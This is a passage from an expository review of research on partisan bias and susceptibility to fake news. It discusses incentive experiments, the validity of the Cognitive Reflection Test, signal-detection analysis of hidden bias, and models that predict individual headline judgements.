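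The two results may be compatible. Rathje's participants judged real political headlines, and some of them probably remembered the events or knew enough to work out which stories were true. Money could lead them to use or admit this knowledge. The workers who read unfamiliar research findings had little besides their opinions to judge by, even if they wanted the bonus. If so, payment reduces partisan discounting mainly where people have knowledge that contradicts their side. The discounting that remains may come from prior beliefs or from motives that a few cents cannot outweigh.

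In both experiments, people knew that someone would check their answers, which does not happen when they read the news. The effect of payment may therefore be better evidence of what people can do than of what they usually do. Rathje's headlines were at least real political news, and the 30 per cent reduction shows that a good part of the bias in such experiments depends on people's goals when they answer.

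### What it takes to call a judgement motivated

Hutmacher and colleagues argue that a biased answer alone does not show motivated reasoning. Researchers must also say what an unbiased answer would have been and show that the person's goal affected the answer, apart from what the person already believed. They warn against "too hot" explanations, which assume a motive without demonstrating one, and "too cold" explanations, which ignore motives.

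Thaler's experiment meets these demands unusually well. The unbiased answer is equal trust in both messages, and prior beliefs should not affect it. In the team experiments, people on Team Spain and Team Greece should have the same thresholds. In the usual headline study, we can't know how believable a reader should find a story that clashes with his politics, because that depends on everything else he believes. A rating of two out of four may be too low for one Trump supporter and about right for another.

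Even with perfect measures of belief, people could disagree over what counts as bias. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss the view that a person whose political outlook rests on experience and argument can reasonably look harder for flaws in evidence that contradicts it. Critics reply that this is reasonable only if the outlook came from a fair reading of the evidence, and that people choose which sources to trust. On a stricter view, people should judge a study's quality regardless of whether they like its result. Experiments that show which of these standards people follow cannot settle which one people ought to follow.

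The stricter standard is easiest to apply to research, because readers can judge a study's methods before learning what it found, as some of Celniker and Ditto's participants did. A headline contains little besides the result and the name of the outlet, so readers have little to judge before they know which side the result helps.

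## What can a correlation with reflection scores show?

The classical account gained much of its support from the finding that people who do well on the CRT are better at telling true headlines from false ones. This correlation shows that people who believe false news are lazy only if the test measures willingness to think. It rules out bias only if differences between readers explain the average gap between belief in the two sides' news, and neither assumption is safe.

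### Reflection or arithmetic?

To solve the bat-and-ball problem, a person has to distrust the answer 10 cents and then work out that the ball costs 5. Someone who distrusts 10 cents but fails to work out the right answer might say 105 cents. The usual scoring gives that person a zero, the same as someone who wrote down 10 cents without checking it.

Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, used people's wrong answers to measure reflection and calculation separately. The reflection score was the share of problems on which a person avoided the tempting answer, and the calculation score was the share of those problems that the person got right. Among about 1,400 Americans given the bat-and-ball problem, 78 per cent gave the tempting answer of 10 cents, 14 per cent answered correctly and 8 per cent made some other mistake. More than a third of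 the people who avoided the tempting answer therefore still got the problem wrong, although Frederick had thought that noticing the error was almost the same as solving the problem.

Sinayev and Peters then examined which score was linked to good judgement on other tasks. In one task, people estimated their chances of going to the dentist for a filling and of going for any reason. Rating the first as more likely is a logical error. People who calculated well made fewer of these errors, and skill at avoiding the tempting answer made no further difference. A second study of 1,478 people covered overconfidence, choices between money now and money later, and personal finances. Sinayev and Peters again concluded that the CRT predicts good decisions because it measures skill with numbers.

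But the score for avoiding tempting answers had a reliability of only about .5, so roughly half of its variation was noise, which limits how well it can predict anything. Most of the outcomes also involved money or probabilities, where arithmetic helps. In a commentary on the paper, Mastrogiorgio (2015) pointed out that the CRT and numeracy tests both require skill with numbers. In another, Pennycook and Ross (2016) argued that the CRT also measures a disposition to think, and that paying people for good answers, as Sinayev and Peters did in some tasks, hides differences in that disposition.

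Pennycook and Ross supported this by reanalysing an earlier study of religious belief, traditional moral values and disgust-based moral judgements. People who avoided the tempting answers were less religious, held less traditional values and relied less on disgust in their moral judgements, with coefficients of about 0.2 each. Neither calculation nor a separate numeracy test predicted any of the three. Judging a headline usually takes no arithmetic either, so these outcomes are closer to judging news than the dentist question is.

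Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, compared numerical CRT problems with standard maths problems and sided with the sceptics. They later joined Frederick, Daniel Kahneman and Andrew Meyer in an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree design together. The five published it as *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024). They gave 4,407 people eight CRT-type problems and eight problems from the maths section of an American graduate entrance exam. The maths problems were about as hard but had no tempting wrong answer.

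Scores on the two tests correlated .75, so the CRT is largely a maths test. But it explained 16 per cent more of the variation in beliefs about evolution, religion, the paranormal and meaningless but impressive-sounding sentences than the maths test did. The maths test was the better predictor of numeracy.

Meyer and colleagues also tested whether the difference comes from a habit of checking one's answers. They told people which problems they had missed and let them try again, which raised the average score from 2.7 to 3.9. People who know where they went wrong no longer need the habit of checking, so the second score should reflect ability more than the first. As expected, the second score was worse at predicting patience, risk-taking and success on trick questions without maths, and better at predicting maths scores. But it predicted people's beliefs equally well. Those beliefs are the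 measure in the study most similar to belief in a headline, so the experiment doesn't settle whether low scorers believe false news because they don't check or because they lack ability.

Another way to reduce the role of arithmetic is to change the questions. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, did this with four new problems. *Tell Us What You Really Think*, a study of a similar verbal test, gives an example of such a problem. If you are running a race and pass the person in second place, what place are you in? (Second, though first is tempting.)

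Pennycook and Rand used Thomson and Oppenheimer's four questions alongside the three original CRT problems, and scores on the two sets correlated at .57. They conceded that the CRT partly measures numeracy, and left it to later research to establish whether the propensity to think analytically, as distinct from the ability, is associated with better judgement of news.

### Familiar questions and noisy scores

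Thomson and Oppenheimer also wanted new problems because many participants already knew the old ones. *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports that 44 per cent of a community sample of 2,272 people had seen the CRT or similar tasks before. Those people scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the others, but they were also younger and better educated, which may account for part of the difference. *Upon Repeated Reflection* (2019) reports three studies with 3,660 people, in which time spent on Mechanical Turk affected answers to the bat-and-ball problem and to others that resembled it. Pennycook and Rand recruited participants from Mechanical Turk for both of their studies.

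Someone who remembers the answers from an earlier survey gets a high score without reflecting. If this happens at random, it adds noise and makes the link between reflection scores and news judgement look weaker than it is. It could also create a false link if people who take many surveys become better at spotting the false headlines that researchers tend to use.

Bialek and Pennycook (2017), in *The cognitive reflection test is robust to multiple exposures*, analyzed data from more than 2,500 people on 17 outcomes and found that repeated exposure to the cognitive reflection test (CRT) never significantly weakened its predictions. But Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, say the effect of repeated exposure is still disputed, because a version of the CRT with altered numbers correlated more strongly with related measures than the original did.

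Weatherhead and colleagues wrote a new four-question test that few people had seen and gave it to 473 adults in Britain and the United States, along with four older questions by Thomson and Oppenheimer. Participants also wrote what they would do in two situations. In one, a health influencer attacked a medicine that their doctor had prescribed. People who did well on the new test were more likely to plan to consult official records or contact the source of the dispute directly, but did not reach different decisions. Scores on the older questions, adjusted for whether people had seen them before, were not linked to these plans. Two short reflection tests can therefore give different results for the same people. The four older questions make up more than half of the test that Pennycook and Rand used.

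Noise in the scores also tends to weaken a correlation, so the link between the underlying traits is probably stronger than the one Pennycook and Rand published. The seven-question test had a reliability of .75 in their first study, so about a quarter of the variation in scores was noise. Dividing their correlation of .27 by the square root of .75 gives .31, an estimate of what a perfectly reliable test would have shown. If their measure of discernment had a reliability of .68, the figure for d′ on political headlines in the study by Hubeny and colleagues, correcting for noise in both measures would give .38. Reflection would then account for about 14 per cent of the variation in discernment instead of 7.

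### Lazy, unskilled or uninformed?

Calling people lazy implies that they could do better if they tried. A low reflection score may instead mean that a person tries and fails, or lacks the knowledge to notice that a false story is implausible.

High scorers don't always seem to try harder. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* reports experiments in which they made more rational choices than low scorers on ordinary decision problems, which had no built-in trap. They took no longer and used the same strategies, but applied them more consistently. This fits the finding in *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* that people who solve a problem on their second look had mostly solved it on their first. Some high scorers may have better intuitions, in which case telling low scorers to slow down would not close the gap.

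Hubeny and colleagues examined what the CRT has in common with three other measures: a questionnaire on open-minded thinking, a task in which people rated how profound nonsense sentences were (their term is bullshit receptivity), and a scale of conspiracy mentality, which measures belief in things like secret organisations that steer politics. They fitted a bifactor model, which divides a person's result on each measure into a part shared by all four and a part specific to that measure, then estimates how each part relates to d′.

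The shared part, called reflective open-mindedness, was associated with a higher d′ for both political headlines and vaccine claims. The parts specific to the CRT, open-minded thinking and conspiracy mentality were also linked to d′ in some cases, but these links did not replicate from one study to the other. So the CRT seems to predict news judgement mainly because of something it shares with questionnaires that have no problems to solve. The analysis was not planned, and samples of 274 and 222 are small for such a complex model.

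A shared factor shows that the four measures are correlated, but not why. The factor could be willingness to think, general intelligence, education, care in answering surveys, or even trust in mainstream sources. In the vaccine study, conspiracy mentality correlated more strongly with d′ (−.48) than the CRT did (.32). People who believe that governments hide the truth may misjudge vaccine claims because of that belief, even if they think hard about them.

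Survey habits are a particular worry, because someone who rushes through a survey will do badly on both the CRT and the headlines. Pennycook and Rand partly dealt with this by counting tempting wrong answers instead of correct ones. Their results hardly changed, which shows that people clicking at random did not create the correlation. But people in a hurry also give tempting wrong answers, and they may be quite careful when they read news that matters to them.

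Knowledge could also explain the correlation. Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres (2023), in *Science Beliefs, Political Ideology, and Cognitive Sophistication*, asked two American samples, of 691 and 1,018 people, how far they agreed with 17 statements on contentious scientific topics. Knowledge of basic science predicted their beliefs most consistently across the topics. People who reasoned well also tended to hold beliefs more in line with science, and the researchers found only weak evidence that reasoning ability widened partisan disagreement.

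If the same is true of news, some low scorers believe false stories because they know too little about politics. Pennycook and Rand dropped the headlines that participants had seen before, but this cannot rule out that explanation.

People may think hard about a news story without trying to work out whether it is true. The survey *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* concludes that analytical thinking protects people only when they direct it at whether a story is true, so scores on tests of analytical thinking may not indicate who is vulnerable. Each CRT problem has one right answer, and people have no reason to prefer a wrong one, but many readers do have such a reason when they judge a headline about Trump.

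### From a correlation to an explanation

If the CRT measured only willingness to think, however, its correlation of .27 with discernment would show that people more willing to think tend to be modestly better at judging news. If both measures follow bell curves and we pick two readers at random, the one with the higher CRT score will be the better judge of headlines about 59 times in 100.

The correlation would still not show why the average reader favours his own side, because it depends only on how people differ from the average, not on the average itself. If every reader became 10 percentage points less likely to believe discordant headlines, true and false alike, partisan discounting would grow a great deal. Everyone's discernment would stay the same, and so would its correlation with reflection, whether the change came from wishful thinking, a rumour about the other party or a shift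 in prior beliefs.

A more relevant test is whether the partisan gap grows with reflection. If it does not, that is evidence against Kahan's claim that deliberation amplifies bias, but not against motivated reasoning in general. In Stagnaro and colleagues' national sample, people did about nine points better with tables whose results suited their politics, regardless of their numeracy. Wishes that affect everyone equally would produce that result, and so would prior beliefs that everyone uses equally.

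Researchers also adjust for other traits, such as education and age, to make sure that reflection itself is responsible. This works only for traits they measure, and measure well. Suppose political knowledge produces the whole link between reflection and discernment, and correlates .50 with CRT scores and .54 with discernment. Reflection and discernment will then correlate .27 (.50 × .54), although reflection has no effect. Adjusting for a perfect measure of knowledge will remove the link. But adjusting for a short quiz with a reliability of .5 will leave a coefficient of about .15, and reflection will seem to have an effect of its own.

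Pennycook and Rand adjusted for age, gender, education and conservatism, but this was a weak safeguard against other explanations. Together, those four accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in CRT scores in the first study, so adjusting for them could not change much. Education might have stood in for ability and knowledge, but it was measured by a single question about the highest level completed, and it correlated only .13 with discernment. The link between CRT scores and discernment survived the adjustment, so these four traits do not explain it, but intelligence or political knowledge still might.

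### How much bias the original test could miss

Pennycook and Rand's main evidence against Kahan was that more reflective people were no more likely to believe false stories that suited their side. This test can miss partisan bias, because reflective people could be more lenient towards their own side but also better at spotting falsehoods, which would hide the leniency.

The signal-detection formulas show how much can stay hidden. Adding d′ to 2c cancels the hit rate and leaves −2z(*F*). Dividing by −2 gives

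z(*F*) = −d′/2 − c

Belief in false headlines therefore falls when d′ rises and increases when the threshold drops. If d′ rises, the threshold can drop by up to half as much without increasing this belief.

Reader A from the earlier example has a d′ of 0.78 and a partisan bias of 0.52. A more reflective Reader D might have a d′ of 1.2. Because D's d′ is 0.42 higher, his threshold for concordant news can be up to 0.21 lower than A's without his believing more concordant falsehoods than A does. If it is 0.21 lower, and his threshold for discordant news is 0.21 higher than A's, his partisan bias is 0.94.

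| | Reader A | Reader D |
|---|---|---|
| Truth sensitivity (d′) | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| Threshold for concordant news | −0.14 | −0.35 |
| Threshold for discordant news | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Partisan bias | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Accepts true concordant headlines | 70% | 83% |
| Accepts false concordant headlines | 40% | 40% |
| Accepts true discordant headlines | 50% | 50% |
| Accepts false discordant headlines | 22% | 12% |

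D's bias is 80 per cent larger than A's, yet he believes as many false concordant headlines and as many true discordant ones as A does. Kahan's account and the classical account make opposite predictions about belief in these two kinds of headline. On average, A is 19 points more likely to accept a concordant headline than a discordant one, and D is 31 points more likely. A researcher who looked only at whether belief in false concordant headlines rises with reflection would miss this difference.

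If the two thresholds move in opposite directions by equal amounts, partisan bias can grow by as much as d′ does without raising belief in friendly falsehoods. If reflective people are also warier of news in general, this hidden bias can grow by another 0.2 for each 0.1 that reflection adds to both thresholds.

This figure is higher than what the test could really miss, because more reflective people in Pennycook and Rand's studies believed fewer false headlines that favored their own side (correlations from −.08 to −.25), whereas D believes as many as A. The same table does contain a faint sign that bias grows with reflection. In all four groups of participants, the two correlations for discordant headlines average between .025 and .04 lower than the two for concordant ones. As people's scores rose, their belief in the other side's news fell slightly more, or rose slightly less, than their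 belief in their own side's.

Differences this small could be due to chance, and correlations with ratings are a rough substitute for thresholds. But the differences are in the same direction as in the pooled American data, where Sultan and colleagues found a modest increase in bias along with a fall in belief in false news that favored people's own side.

### The headlines affect the answer

The link between reflection and discernment also depends on which headlines researchers choose, because reflective people judge a story by how plausible it is. In Pennycook and Rand's model, the effect of reflection on belief among Clinton supporters ranged from −0.62 for the least plausible headline to 0.54 for the most plausible. The figures for Trump supporters were almost the same.

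Those figures can be used to estimate results for other sets of headlines, if we assume that the effect of reflection on belief depends only on a headline's plausibility, scored from 0 to 1, and changes linearly with it. If a study's false headlines average 0.2 and its true ones 0.7, reflection will lower belief in the false headlines by 0.39 and raise belief in the true ones by 0.19, for a gain in discernment of 0.58. The same readers, with the same habits of thought, will show no gain if the true and false headlines are equally plausible. If the false headlines are slightly more plausible, say 0.6 against 0.5, reflective people will do worse than others by about 0.12.

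False headlines taken from fact-checking sites tend to be implausible. Pennycook and Rand note that people who invent stories to spread online give up plausibility to get attention. Their headlines may therefore represent viral hoaxes fairly well but are less suited to representing other false claims, such as a misquoted statistic. Each political camp rated the plausibility of the 44 political headlines, and 54 of the resulting 88 ratings were below the midpoint of the scale. Among those, plausibility clearly predicted how reflection was related to belief (a correlation of .65). Among the 34 above the midpoint, the correlation was .30 and only marginally significant. Pennycook and Rand attribute the weaker result to having few highly plausible headlines, but this shortage also makes their evidence about plausible news thinner than their evidence about far-fetched news.

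A correlation between reflection and discernment therefore depends partly on the headlines used, as the size of the truth effect did in the study by Schwalbe and colleagues. Two studies can find different correlations even if their participants think the same way.

How many false headlines a reader accepts also depends on how much of the news they see comes from each side. Participants saw equal numbers of concordant and discordant headlines, but Pennycook and Rand cite research on Facebook in which discordant stories made up only 24 per cent of liberals' news and 35 per cent of conservatives'. With an equal mix, Reader D accepts 26 per cent of false headlines and Reader A accepts 31 per cent. If only 24 per cent are discordant, D accepts 33 per cent and A accepts 36 per cent. D's advantage about halves because it comes entirely from rejecting the other side's false headlines, and he now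 sees fewer of them.

### From groups to single readers

A correlation across people may not describe how any one of them thinks. A reflection score is one number for each person, so it cannot explain why the same person believes one headline and rejects the next. Belief in a headline must depend on its features and on how they fit with what the reader knows and wants.

Borukhson and colleagues, for example, tried to predict single answers. Their classical formula sets the chance that a person accepts a real headline at a fixed starting value plus an amount that depends on the person's CRT score. It uses a second pair of numbers for fake headlines, and all four numbers are the same for everybody. For a given reader, the formula therefore gives every real headline the same chance of being accepted and every fake one the same lower chance, whichever party the headline favours.

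In Pennycook and Rand's two datasets, the classical formula did better than the motivated System 2 formula but worse than the simple rule that everybody judges every headline correctly. The order was the same in a third dataset, with 485 people and 36 headlines, where the classical formula matched 71 per cent of answers, the motivated formula 59 per cent and the simple rule 79 per cent.

Part of that shortfall may come from the scoring. The classical formula yields a probability, and making predictions at random with that probability loses some of the information in it. If a reader accepts 70 per cent of real headlines, randomly predicting acceptance 70 per cent of the time will match his answers only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always predicting acceptance will match 70 per cent. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against the classical account.

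Borukhson and colleagues did better with a rule based on familiarity, by which a reader accepts every headline more familiar than some cut-off and rejects the rest. They measured familiarity in separate samples and fitted the cut-off to each reader. The rule matched 75 per cent of answers in Pennycook and Rand's data and 74 per cent in the third dataset, without using any information about which headlines were true. The fitting favours the rule, because a cut-off set for each reader can always match someone who accepts or rejects nearly everything. Even so, a reader may accept a story because he has heard something like it before, which involves neither careful thought nor party loyalty.

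Borukhson and colleagues also had a computer choose, for each participant, whichever of two formulas fitted that person's answers better. The best pairs matched 79 per cent of answers in the first two datasets and 83 per cent in the third, and many of them combined familiarity with a formula based on reflection. The researchers suggest that different people may judge news in different ways, or that one person may use several. The improvement is weak evidence for this suggestion because, as they partly acknowledge, picking the better of two formulas after seeing the answers can only raise the score. A proper test would need many more answers from each person, so that researchers could choose a formula using some headlines and check it on others.
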